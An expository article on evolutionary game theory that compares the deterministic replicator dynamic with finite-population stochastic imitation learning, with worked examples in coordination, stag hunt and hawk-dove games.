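# Replicator dynamics and stochastic social learning: how each selects strategies and beliefs

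## Two models of how behaviour spreads in a population

Replicator dynamics and stochastic social learning are two mathematical models of how behaviour spreads through a population. Both belong to evolutionary game theory, which follows the changing shares of strategies instead of asking what a perfectly rational player would choose. In replicator dynamics, a strategy's share rises or falls smoothly according to how well it performs, and chance plays no part. In stochastic social learning, a limited number of individuals observe one another, one at a time, and copy someone who did better, with chance playing a large part. Much of the theory concerns when this difference in the role of chance matters.

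The field began in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces it to R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Whichever sex is rarer has more grandchildren on average, and this advantage lasts until the numbers are equal. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price used similar reasoning to build a theory of animal contests. Social scientists took it up later, partly because "evolution" can also mean cultural change, and partly because the theory assumes far less reasoning by people than ordinary game theory does.

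### The agents and their games

Agents in a population repeatedly meet in pairs to play a game, and each agent is equally likely to meet any other. Each uses one strategy at a time and sometimes changes it. Most of the examples below use three small games.

| Game | Strategy | Payoffs to an agent who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | A | 1 against A, 0 against B |
| | B | 0 against A, 2 against B |
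| Stag hunt | Stag | 4 against stag, 0 against hare |
| | Hare | 3 against stag, 3 against hare |
| Hawk-dove | Hawk | −1 against hawk, 2 against dove |
| | Dove | 0 against hawk, 1 against dove |

The coordination game could describe two people choosing between technical standards that work only if both choose the same one. Standard B is the better of the two. In the stag hunt, hunting stag has the higher payoff but requires a partner, while hunting hare is safe because a hunter can catch one alone. Hawk-dove comes from the work of Maynard Smith and Price. Two animals contest a resource worth 2. Hawks fight for it, doves retreat from a fight, and two doves share. When two hawks meet, one wins 2 and the other is injured and loses 4, so their average payoff is −1.

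The *population state* is the list of shares using each strategy, for example 60 per cent stag and 40 per cent hare. A strategy's *expected payoff* is what it earns on average against the population in its current state. A stag hunter earns 4 if she meets another stag hunter and 0 if she doesn't, so when half the population hunts stag, stag has an expected payoff of 2, against 3 for hare. An agent's *realised outcome* is what it actually earns in one encounter, which can depend on luck. For a stag hunter this is always 4 or 0, so it never equals the expected payoff of 2.

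A population state is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent could raise her expected payoff by switching strategy alone. The stag hunt has three equilibria: all-hare, since a lone stag hunter earns nothing; all-stag; and a mixture with exactly three quarters hunting stag, where both strategies earn 3. The coordination game also has three: all-A, all-B, and a mixture with one third playing B, where both strategies earn 2/3.

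Hawk-dove works the other way round. A lone hawk among doves earns 2 while the doves earn 1, and a lone dove among hawks earns 0 while hawks mostly lose. The rarer strategy does better, so the only equilibrium of the population is half hawks and half doves, with everyone earning 1/2. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the game as having no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning none without a mixture. That is true only of symmetric equilibria. Two players with distinct roles could settle on one being the hawk and the other the dove, but agents in a single population have no roles to tell them which to be.)

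When a game has several equilibria, the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one to expect. Everyone in the stag hunt would prefer all-stag, but hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either, with an expected payoff of 3 rather than 2. Game theorists call all-stag *payoff-dominant* and hare *risk-dominant*. One way to find out which equilibrium a population will reach is to model how it gets there. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, accept that the answer may then depend on where the population started and on fine details of how agents learn. They do not see this as a flaw in the approach, because if those details change the equilibrium, then the institutions in which people learn a game matter, and a theory that ignores them is incomplete.

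### A smooth path and a random one

*Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Taylor and Jonker, 1978) starts from the idea that the better a strategy does now, the more agents will use it later. This could happen because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well, or because successful individuals have more offspring, who behave as their parents did. The paper models the second mechanism and derives the *replicator dynamic*, a differential equation in which each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its expected payoff minus the population average. The population is in effect infinite, so individual luck cancels out and the starting state determines the whole path. A coordination game that starts with half the population on B moves steadily towards all-B. The dynamic cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses or eliminate one in finite time, though a strategy's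 share may shrink towards zero.

*Stochastic social learning* replaces the infinite population with a finite number of agents. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) describes a common version. Every agent plays one game against a random opponent. A random draw then picks two agents, a learner and a role model. If the role model earned more, the learner copies her strategy with a probability that depends on the difference in earnings; otherwise, the learner keeps her own. Then the agents play again. In a population of 1,000, there are 1,000 draws per unit of time, so each agent gets one chance to reconsider on average, though some get several and others none.

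Luck matters because agents compare realised outcomes. Suppose a large population is playing the coordination game, half on A and half on B, and a random A player is compared with a random B player. Half the time, the B player has met another B and is ahead with 2. A quarter of the time, the B player has met an A and earned nothing, while the A player has met another A and earned 1. In the remaining quarter, both have earned nothing. B therefore wins twice as many comparisons as A, but a run of wins for A can still push the population towards A, even though B has the higher expected payoff.

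Other models include less of this randomness. Binmore and Samuelson assume that agents play so often between revisions that their opponents are a fair sample of the population, then add a separate random shock to each agent's payoff. The choice between average payoffs and realised outcomes can have large effects. Fontanari points to a game based on majority voting in which all players have the same average payoff but different realised outcomes. Agents who compared averages would never switch, while agents who compare outcomes keep switching.

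The two models are still closely related. Fontanari shows that the random process becomes the replicator dynamic as the population grows without limit, if the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in payoffs. With a finite population or a different copying rule, the two models can give different results.

### Where a random path can end

Each draw changes at most one agent's strategy. If 60 of 100 agents hunt stag, the next count can only be 59, 60 or 61, and the probability of each depends only on the current count, not on earlier ones. A random process with this property is called a *Markov chain*.

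If the count reaches 0 or 100, copying can never change it again, because nobody still uses the other strategy. A state that the process can never leave is called an *absorbing state*. When agents only copy, every uniform population is one, as *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) notes. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) applies this to a game in which citizens choose whether to commit crimes and inspectors choose whether to check on them. The game's equilibrium is a mixture. But if agents change strategy only by imitating more successful peers, all citizens in a finite population must eventually do the same thing, and so must all inspectors, so the mixture cannot last.

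The hawk-dove game has the same problem. The replicator dynamic takes any mixed population to half hawks and half doves and keeps it there. A finite population of copiers will stay near that mixture, perhaps for a very long time, but will eventually become all hawks or all doves, neither of which is an equilibrium of the game.

Agents may also try things nobody around them is doing. *Experimentation* is a small probability of adopting a strategy at random, known in the literature by the biological term mutation. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), it can happen in every period rather than as a single disturbance. In an all-hare population, an occasional agent goes after a stag, catches nothing and soon returns to hares. Very rarely, enough agents try it at about the same time for stag hunting to yield more than hare hunting, and the whole population may follow.

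With experimentation of this kind, no state is absorbing, and the process will visit every state again and again. The *stationary distribution* gives the fraction of time it spends in each state over an unlimited horizon. Suppose experimentation is so rare that the population is nearly always all-stag or all-hare, and that in any period an all-stag population has a 3 in 1,000 chance of switching to hare, while an all-hare population has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to stag. The population then spends three quarters of its time hunting hares. This fraction depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. As Sandholm explains in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, the stationary distribution also gives the probability of finding the population in each state at a sufficiently distant date, wherever it started.

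### Beliefs in place of strategies

Both models can describe the spread of beliefs as well as strategies, because beliefs guide choices and choices affect payoffs. For example, an agent will hunt stag if she believes that nine in ten others will do so, but will hunt hares if she believes that only half will. An agent who copies a more successful neighbour's belief also adopts the behaviour that follows from it.

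Urbano Arellano and Wang (2023) build a model of this kind in *Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation*. Each agent applies one general rule, such as an optimistic or pessimistic outlook, to every situation she faces. She compares her result with that of someone who faced the same situation, and may adopt that person's rule if it did better. They assume a continuum of agents, so individual luck averages out across the population even though each agent learns by copying.

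A belief's share of an economy's consumption can also grow without anyone changing their mind. In *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020), people with different beliefs about the economy invest accordingly, and a belief's share of total consumption grows when it gave an above-average probability to what then happened. Suppose two people start with equal shares, and one gives an event a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.4. If the event occurs, the first person's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Norman shows that these shares follow a version of the replicator dynamic in which the probability a belief gave to the actual event replaces a strategy's payoff.

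In both models, a belief spreads because of the payoff from acting on it, which need not depend on whether the belief is accurate. In an all-hare population, the belief that nobody will hunt stag is correct, but only because everyone acts on it.

### How long is the long run?

A model's predictions depend heavily on the time horizon. Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four. In the *short run*, the population has had little time to move from its starting point. In the *medium run*, it starts to respond to payoffs. In the *long run*, it may reach an equilibrium, and its starting point determines which one. In the *ultralong run*, random shocks repeatedly move it from near one equilibrium to near another, until the starting point no longer matters and the population spends a stable share of its time near each equilibrium.

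If 80 of 100 agents in a stag hunt start out hunting stag, and agents occasionally experiment, the number hunting stag stays near 80 at first. It then climbs until nearly everyone hunts stag, because stag earns 3.2 on average when 80 agents hunt it, while hare earns 3. If only 40 had started out hunting stag, nearly everyone would come to hunt hare. Over a long enough time, though, either population will switch to the other equilibrium and later switch back, so an observer who arrives late enough could not tell which population started with 80 stag hunters.

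Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, apply the four horizons to laboratory experiments. In the short run, subjects follow habits from outside the laboratory that the task's wording brings to mind. Later they begin to learn, and with enough practice they may settle on an equilibrium. Jumps between equilibria happen only in the ultralong run, which the economists guess is too far off to matter for the experimental data they had.

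Their own calculations show how much can change even between the medium and the long run. They studied the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, here 40 units, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. They added a little noise to the replicator dynamic by assuming that some agents misread the game. When 1 per cent of proposers and 0.01 per cent of responders misread it, the most common offer seemed to settle at 9 after each agent had reconsidered about a dozen times. When the calculation ran until nothing changed to fifteen decimal places, the system ended at an offer of 1, so stopping at 9 would have given the wrong equilibrium.

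Time horizons have confusing names in this literature. Mailath and colleagues use "long-run equilibrium" for what Binmore and Samuelson call an ultralong-run equilibrium. Two terms are enough to compare the models here. The *intermediate period* covers Binmore and Samuelson's medium and long runs, when the population responds to payoffs and may settle near an equilibrium before a rare run of chance moves it elsewhere. The *long run*, from here on, means their ultralong run, by which time the process has either reached an absorbing state or settled into its stationary distribution. Their short run needs no separate name because the population has barely moved.

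The number of years each term covers varies between populations. A small population that experiments often may reach its long run quickly, while a large one that rarely experiments may not reach it soon enough to matter to its members.

*Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) compares the replicator dynamic with finite populations of imitators in a game where each member of a group gains by free-riding on the others. When the finite populations started well away from the boundary between starting points that lead to different outcomes, they stayed very close to the replicator dynamic's deterministic path. Eventually, however, each finite population became all cooperators or all defectors and stayed that way.

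Binmore and Samuelson attribute the difference between the horizons to the order in which a theorist takes two limits. If population size goes to infinity first, the shocks average out and leave the replicator dynamic, which is a good guide to the intermediate period. If time goes to infinity first, while the population is still finite, the shocks have time to affect the outcome, and the replicator dynamic is no longer an adequate model.

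## The replicator dynamic

### From births to shares

Taylor and Jonker derive the replicator dynamic from a population whose members reproduce. Each individual uses one strategy all its life and passes it on to its offspring. Payoffs are rates of reproduction minus rates of death, so over a short time Δt, an individual whose strategy has an expected payoff of F adds F × Δt individuals to the population on average. If F is negative, users of that strategy die faster than they reproduce.

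Suppose that nᵢ individuals out of N use strategy i, so its share is xᵢ = nᵢ/N. Their number grows at the rate Fᵢ(x), the expected payoff of strategy i when the population state is x. The whole population grows at the average payoff, in which each strategy counts according to its share. A fraction grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator, which gives the replicator dynamic:

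rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (Fᵢ(x) − average payoff)

The term in brackets is the proportional growth rate of the share, and multiplying it by xᵢ gives the absolute change. A strategy with more users has more parents to pass it on, so with the same payoff advantage, a strategy that half the population uses gains share 50 times as fast as one that 1 per cent uses.

Suppose 1,000 agents play the coordination game, half playing A and half playing B. A has an expected payoff of 0.5 and B of 1, so the average is 0.75. After 0.01 units of time, there are on average 502.5 A players and 505 B players. Both groups have grown, but B's share has risen from 0.5 to 505/1,007.5, or about 0.50124. The equation gives almost the same increase, 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) × 0.01 = 0.00125, and the discrepancy disappears as the time step shrinks.

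The replicator dynamic depends only on differences in payoff. In the textbook *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Weibull (1995) gives every individual the same background birth rate and death rate, both unrelated to the game, and both cancel out of the equation. Negative payoffs, such as the −1 that hawks earn against each other, therefore cause no difficulty, and the strategies' shares evolve in the same way whether the population is growing or shrinking. Doubling every payoff makes the shares move twice as fast along the same path.

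According to Weibull, Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund introduced the name later, in 1983, borrowing Richard Dawkins's word "replicator" for anything that gets copied. Here the replicators are the strategies, not the individuals who use them. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the same equation had already appeared in population genetics and in models of chemical networks. It also describes how a population of individuals who copy one another changes on average under one particular copying rule.

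The derivation shows why the dynamic cannot introduce a strategy. If nobody uses strategy i, then xᵢ is zero and so is its rate of change, however well the strategy would have done. A strategy already in use cannot vanish in finite time, because the proportional rate at which its share shrinks is bounded. In the stag hunt, all payoffs lie between 0 and 4, so no strategy's payoff can be more than 4 below the average. A share that starts at 0.5 is therefore at least 0.5 × e^(−4t) at time t. At t = 10 this lower bound is about 2 × 10^(−18), which is positive but far less than one individual's share of any real population.

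### The three games

When there are only two strategies, one number describes the population. If x is the share of the first strategy, the equation simplifies to:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (payoff of the first strategy − payoff of the second)

As long as both strategies are in use, x(1 − x) is positive, so x rises whenever the first strategy has the higher expected payoff. When players are paired at random, only three patterns are possible unless the two strategies always earn the same: one strategy takes over from any mixed start, which one takes over depends on the starting point, or the two coexist.

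| Game | x is the share using | Payoff lead of that strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | B | 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1 | All-A from below 1/3, all-B from above |
| Stag hunt | Stag | 4x − 3 | All-hare from below 3/4, all-stag from above |
| Hawk-dove | Hawk | (2 − 3x) − (1 − x) = 1 − 2x | Half hawks from any mixed start |

In the coordination game, B's share x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(3x − 1), which is zero when x is 0, 1/3 or 1. B's share grows if it is above the *threshold* of 1/3 and shrinks if it is below. The threshold is only a third because matching on B gives players twice the payoff of matching on A.

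The equation for this game has an exact solution. Rearranging it to give the time spent on each small change in x, and adding up those times from a starting share of 0.5, gives the time t at which B's share reaches x:

t = −ln x − ½ ln(1 − x) + (3/2) ln(3x − 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At x = 0.5 the three terms cancel, so t is zero. At x = 0.99 they are about 0.01, 2.30 and 1.02, so B's share reaches 0.99 after about 3.3 units of time. It passes 0.75 at t = 1.3 and 0.9 at t = 2.1. Growth is slow near the end because few A players are left to replace, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes another 1.2 units.

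The population takes much longer to converge when it starts near the threshold, because the two strategies then earn almost the same. B's share takes 4.6 units of time to rise from 0.4 to 0.99, and 7.9 units if it starts at 0.34. If it starts at 0.3, it falls instead, reaching 0.01 after 6.6 units.

The stag hunt works the same way, but with a much higher threshold. Even when 70 per cent of the population hunt stag, doing so has an expected payoff of 2.8, less than the 3 from hunting hare, so the population moves towards all-hare. The formula for the mixed equilibrium in Sandholm's 2007 survey *Evolutionary Game Theory* implies that the threshold is the payoff from a hare divided by the payoff from a successful stag hunt. If a stag were worth 12 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to a quarter of the population.

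The game comes from a passage by Rousseau about a hunter who leaves his post in a deer hunt to chase a passing hare. Skyrms (2001) calls it a prototype of the social contract in *The Stag Hunt*. Under the replicator dynamic, with the payoffs used here, a population would reach such a contract only if more than three quarters of its members hunted stag from the start.

In hawk-dove, the hawks' payoff advantage over doves shrinks as the population nears the even mixture, so the change slows. A population that starts with 10 per cent hawks reaches 40 per cent after about 3.8 units of time and 49 per cent after about 8.4. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the resource divided by the cost of injury, here 2/4. If the cost of injury were 20, only a tenth of the population would be hawks. Maynard Smith used examples like this to explain why many animals settle contests by display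 and rarely fight seriously.

Although strategies spread by earning more than the average payoff, that average need not rise. In the hawk-dove population that starts with 10 per cent hawks, it falls from 0.98 to 0.5, because each new hawk lowers the others' payoffs by more than it gains. In a stag hunt that starts with 70 per cent hunting stag, the average falls from 2.86 to about 2.44 before climbing to 3. According to Weibull, the average can never fall if the two players in every encounter receive the same payoff. The coordination game meets this condition. Its average payoff has a minimum of 2/3 at the threshold and rises from there to 1 if the population goes to all-A and to 2 if it goes to all-B.

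### Which states are stable

A *rest point* is a population state in which no strategy's share changes. This happens exactly when every strategy in use has the same expected payoff, so every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. Every population in which everyone plays the same strategy is also a rest point, even if it is not an equilibrium. For example, all-dove is a rest point of hawk-dove, although a single hawk would earn twice as much as the doves around it.

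A rest point is *stable* if populations that start close enough to it stay close, and *asymptotically stable* if they also converge to it. The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory is the set of basic results that connect these properties to equilibrium.

Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, a result Weibull credits to Immanuel Bomze. If a rest point is not an equilibrium, some unused strategy would earn more than the strategies in use. When a few individuals adopt it, expected payoffs barely change, so they still earn more than average, and their share grows exponentially until the population has moved away from the rest point. For example, if hawks enter an all-dove population at a share of 0.001, their share at first grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time.

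Not every Nash equilibrium is stable under the replicator dynamic. In the coordination game, the population is at a Nash equilibrium when one third play B, but the slightest change in the shares sends it towards all-A or all-B. The replicator dynamic therefore rules out some equilibria without assuming that anyone reasons about the game. If a population starts with every strategy in use and eventually settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. With three or more strategies, it may cycle forever instead.

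An equilibrium is *strict* if anyone who switched alone would earn strictly less. In a single population, a strict equilibrium must be uniform, because the strategies in a mixed equilibrium all earn the same and an agent could switch between them without earning less. Every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable. When nearly everyone uses the equilibrium strategy, it still earns more than any alternative, so its share grows towards 1. For example, all-A is a strict equilibrium of the coordination game. If 5 per cent switch to B, A's expected payoff is 0.95 and B's is 0.1, so B dies out. All-B, all-stag and all-hare are also strict equilibria.

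Hawks and doves both earn 1/2 at the stable mixture in hawk-dove, so the mixture is not strict. It is, however, an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, a concept that Maynard Smith and Price devised five years before Taylor and Jonker's paper. A state is an ESS if a small group that switches to any other strategy or mixture of strategies then earns less on average than the rest of the population. At an even mixture of hawks and doves, a group of extra hawks earns less because its members fight one another more often than the others do, and a group of extra doves earns less because it misses chances to exploit other doves.

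The test compares payoffs at one moment and does not describe how the population moves, so the asymptotic stability of an ESS has to be proved separately. Taylor and Jonker proved it under a mild technical condition. A year later, Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, removed the condition with a much shorter proof. They raise each strategy's share xᵢ to the power pᵢ, its share at the ESS, and multiply the results. This product is largest when the population is at the ESS. Its proportional growth rate is the payoff that the ESS mixture earns against the current population, minus the population's average payoff. Near an ESS this difference is positive, so the product rises and the population approaches the ESS.

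For hawk-dove, the product is the square root of x(1 − x), which has its maximum at x = 1/2. The product's proportional growth rate is 2(x − 1/2)², which is positive everywhere except at x = 1/2, so the population approaches half hawks from every mixed start.

With two strategies, an asymptotically stable state where small disturbances die out exponentially is always an ESS, but with three strategies it need not be. Taylor and Jonker give an example with a stable mixture of strategies 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 15, 11 and 9. A small group that mixes only strategies 1 and 2, in the proportions 18 and 17, can invade it in the sense of the ESS test. The newcomers and the original mixture earn the same against the original population, but against the newcomers, the newcomers earn 2.26 on average and the original mixture earns 2.24.

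But the newcomers do not pool their payoffs. Against their own group, those using strategy 2 earn about twice as much as those using strategy 1, so strategy 2 spreads and the group loses its original proportions. The population then spirals back to the old mixture. An ESS would withstand even a group that pooled its payoffs to keep its proportions fixed. Stability under the replicator dynamic does not require this. Taylor and Jonker nevertheless expected biologists to keep using the ESS, partly because it is easy to check and needs no assumption about how payoffs turn into growth.

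### Why dominated strategies die out

A strategy is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy, or some mixture of strategies, earns more in every population state. None of the three games has a strictly dominated strategy, but the prisoner's dilemma does, namely cooperation. In Sandholm's version, a cooperator earns 2 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, while a defector earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector. Defecting therefore earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the others do.

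It might seem obvious that such a strategy must disappear. But a strategy's share grows whenever it earns more than average, and in a game with several strategies, a dominated one may do so for a while if others are doing worse still. The proof, which Weibull attributes to Ethan Akin, avoids this problem by comparing the dominated strategy only with the one that dominates it. In the ratio of two shares, the average payoff cancels:

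growth rate of xᵢ/xⱼ = Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore shrinks exponentially at rate 1. Even if 99 per cent cooperate at first, the ratio falls from 99 to about 0.0045 after ten units of time, so fewer than one in 200 still cooperate.

In other games the payoff gap varies with the population state, but it never falls below some positive minimum, so the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the dominating strategy's share shrinks towards zero at least exponentially. Since the dominating strategy's share cannot exceed 1, the dominated strategy's share must also approach zero. If a mixed strategy dominates, the same argument works with a weighted product of the shares of the strategies in the mixture.

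Every strategy must be in use at the start, because a dominating strategy that nobody uses cannot drive out any others. Once the dominated strategies have become negligible, other strategies may be dominated in the remaining game, and these die out in turn. After enough time, the population looks as if its members had reasoned about one another's rationality, although each has only used its parent's strategy.

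*Weakly dominated* strategies, which never earn more than some alternative and sometimes earn less, can survive. In an example from Weibull, strategy 1 earns more than strategy 2 against strategy 3 and the same otherwise. Strategy 3 is strictly dominated, and as it dies out, strategy 2's disadvantage fades. Strategy 2 can therefore keep any share of the population, depending on where the population began. Refusing small offers in the ultimatum game is also weakly dominated, since a responder loses money by it only when someone makes such an offer.

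### Maynard Smith's version

Another equation often goes by the same name. Maynard Smith's version starts from separate generations. If a strategy's users leave 10 per cent more offspring than average, its share in the next generation is 10 per cent larger, so the new share is the old one multiplied by the strategy's payoff and divided by the average payoff. When the changes between generations are small, this is close to a continuous equation:

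rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (Fᵢ(x) − average payoff) / average payoff

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this form to Taylor and Jonker, but their continuous equation does not divide by the average payoff. Dividing by the average makes sense only if it is positive, so modellers usually add a baseline to the payoffs. Without it, an all-hawk population in the hawk-dove game would have an average payoff of −1, and dividing by that would reverse the direction of selection.

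For a single population, the two versions differ only in speed. Maynard Smith's version divides every strategy's rate of change by the same positive number, so the population follows the same path, with the same thresholds and stable states. Sandholm notes that this version is relatively fast where the average payoff is low. In the coordination game, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to nearly 2 as B spreads from a share of 0.5 to 0.99. This takes 3.3 units of time in Taylor and Jonker's version and 4.6 in Maynard Smith's. If every payoff were 10 higher, the first time would stay the same but the second would rise to about 38, because an advantage of 1 matters less when individuals already have many offspring.

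With two populations, such as buyers and sellers, the choice of equation can also affect the direction of motion, because Maynard Smith's version divides each population's rates of change by that population's average payoff. Suppose that under Taylor and Jonker's equation one strategy is gaining 0.1 per unit of time among buyers and another is gaining 0.1 among sellers. If the average payoff is 1 for buyers and 2 for sellers, the gains under Maynard Smith's version are 0.1 and 0.05. The two populations then take a different joint path, which may lead to a different equilibrium.

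### What the equation leaves open

In a game with several stable equilibria, the population's starting point alone determines the outcome, but the replicator dynamic does not explain how the population came to start there. The dynamic is also deterministic, so it gives no probabilities for different outcomes. The coordination game always goes to all-B from a B share of 0.34 and to all-A from 0.33.

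How often the stag hunt ends at all-hare depends on where populations start. If every starting share were equally likely, it would end there three times out of four. But a population in which people already hunt together might almost always start above the threshold.

Asymptotic stability guarantees only that a population recovers from one sufficiently small disturbance, after which the equation runs without interruption. In the coordination game, all-A recovers if fewer than a third of the population switch to B, and all-B recovers if fewer than two thirds switch to A. All-B can therefore withstand a larger disturbance, but the equation contains no chance events, so it cannot give the probability of a disturbance of either size.

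## Copying only those who did better, one revision at a time

### One revision

In each revision of stochastic social learning, one of the N agents is chosen uniformly at random as the learner, and a role model is then drawn from the other N − 1. The learner either copies the role model's strategy or keeps her own.

Many revisions change nothing because the learner draws a role model who already uses the same strategy. If five of ten agents play A and five play B, the chance of this is 4/9. When their strategies differ, the *copying rule* gives the probability that the learner copies, given what both earned.

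Under *imitate-if-better*, only the order of the two payoffs matters:

probability of copying = 1 if the role model earned more, and 0 otherwise

Under *proportional imitation*, the size of the difference matters too:

probability of copying = (role model's payoff − learner's payoff) / Δ if the role model earned more, and 0 otherwise

Here Δ is the largest payoff difference possible in the game, so the probability never exceeds 1. In the coordination game, Δ is 2. An A player who earned 0 and sees a B player who earned 2 will always switch to B under either rule. If she had earned 1 instead, she would always switch under imitate-if-better, but only half the time under proportional imitation.

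The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* considers imitation rules more realistic if they take the size of the payoff difference into account. But proportional imitation requires more of the learner, who has to measure how much better the role model did and know Δ.

### Rules that sometimes copy a worse performer

Many models use rules under which a learner may also copy someone who earned less. The most common is the *Fermi rule*, which takes its formula from statistical mechanics:

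probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (role model's payoff − learner's payoff)))

β, called the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* introduced the rule to finite populations so that one formula would cover every case from pure chance to strict imitation. At β = 0, learners copy half the time regardless of payoffs. As β grows, the rule approaches imitate-if-better, except that learners still copy half the time after a tie.

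In an example from *Learning and Evolutionary Dynamics*, an online textbook chapter, two of four students cite a textbook and two cite a preprint. Citing the textbook earns 1 on average and citing the preprint earns 4/3. With β = 1, a student who cites the textbook copies one who cites the preprint with probability 0.582, and the reverse happens with probability 0.418, so the better strategy has only a small advantage. Adding the same amount to every payoff would not change these probabilities, while doubling every payoff would have the same effect as doubling β, as *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out.

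The *Moran process*, from population genetics, selects a parent from the whole population instead of comparing two agents. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, liken it to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have larger fields. Each spin picks a parent, whose single offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. Fitness is a weighted average of a background value of 1 and the payoff from the game. Suppose the two have equal weight, and five of ten agents play A and five play B in the coordination game. The average payoffs are then 4/9 for A and 8/9 for B, which gives a fitness of 0.72 for A players and 0.94 for B players. In one step, the number of B players rises with probability 0.28 and falls with probability 0.22.

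One reason to allow copying of worse performers is that people make mistakes. Fontanari's model rules out such copying, but Fontanari accepts that a more realistic model would have to let it happen sometimes.

### Two meanings of "better"

A role model may count as better because her strategy has a higher expected payoff or because she happened to earn more. When individuals copy only better performers, the definition used determines whether the population can move in both directions or only in one.

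Suppose agents compare expected payoffs. All users of a strategy then have the same payoff, so with two strategies, copying can go only one way in each state. In a coordination game with ten agents, k of whom play B, a B player's opponent is one of nine others, of whom k − 1 play B. Her expected payoff is 2(k − 1)/9, while an A player's is (9 − k)/9. B is ahead when k is at least 4, and A is ahead otherwise. A population that starts with four B players can therefore only gain more, until all ten play B, while one that starts with three can only lose them, until all ten play A. Chance affects only how long this takes.

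In hawk-dove, the same kind of comparison would take ten agents from any mixed start to six hawks and four doves. Both strategies then earn 1/3, so copying stops. (The balance is at six hawks rather than five because no hawk can meet itself.)

Comparing expected payoffs makes sense if agents play many games between revisions, as they do in Binmore and Samuelson's model. *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026) makes the same assumption for agents who earn payoffs by making predictions.

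Even a moderate number of games removes much of the luck. In a large population split evenly between A and B, A players win 25 per cent of the comparisons when each agent plays one game, but only about 6 per cent when agents compare their averages over ten games.

Other models let luck affect payoffs, sometimes for practical reasons. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, has each agent choose a single co-player and applies the Fermi rule to the resulting payoffs. This allowed simulations with up to 100,000 agents, while an earlier study in which everyone played everyone else had at most 200. Nowak reports that giving agents more co-players did not change the results. But each encounter in this model is an endlessly repeated game with an exactly calculated average payoff, so luck affects only whom agents meet and how often they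 play, and has a much smaller effect than it would in a game played once.

### Ten agents in the coordination game

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Analysis of these models*, work out the probabilities of each step for the coordination game when agents use imitate-if-better and compare realised outcomes. Again, let k of the N agents play B. The number of B players rises by one if three things happen:

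- The learner plays A, which has probability (N − k)/N.
- The role model plays B, which has probability k/(N − 1).
- The role model met another B player and earned 2, which has probability (k − 1)/(N − 1).

The learner's own payoff makes no difference, because an A player never earns more than 1. The number of B players falls by one if four things happen:

- The learner plays B, which has probability k/N.
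- The role model plays A, which has probability (N − k)/(N − 1).
- The learner met an A player and earned 0, which has probability (N − k)/(N − 1).
- The role model met another A player and earned 1, which has probability (N − k − 1)/(N − 1).

Multiplying the probabilities in each list gives the chance of a step up or down. For ten agents split evenly, the chance of a step up is 5/10 × 5/9 × 4/9, or about 0.123, and the chance of a step down is 5/10 × 5/9 × 5/9 × 4/9, or about 0.069. In the remaining 81 per cent of revisions, nothing changes. If the same agents compared expected payoffs instead, the chance of a step up would be 0.278 and the chance of a step down would be zero.

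Proportional imitation makes two of these switches less likely. An A player who earned 1 copies a successful B player only half the time, and a B player who earned 0 copies a successful A player only half the time. The table shows both rules for ten agents who compare realised outcomes.

| B players | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | Imitate-if-better: up | Imitate-if-better: down | Proportional imitation: up | Proportional imitation: down |
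|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.052 | 0.121 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.123 | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 1.33 | 0.156 | 0.017 | 0.138 | 0.009 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.089 | 0 | 0.089 | 0 |

With four B players, B has the higher expected payoff. But under imitate-if-better, the number of B players is more likely to fall than to rise, because A players win more of the comparisons, though by smaller margins. Proportional imitation gives more weight to larger margins, so B is more likely to gain under that rule.

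Nobody copies a lone player of either strategy. A lone B player has no one to match with, so she always earns 0, which cannot be more than anyone else earned. The factor k − 1 in the upward probability is then zero. The same is true of a lone A player among B players. One person who tries B, the better standard, therefore cannot lead others to switch by example, and she will go back to A once she is the learner and her role model is an A player who found a match.

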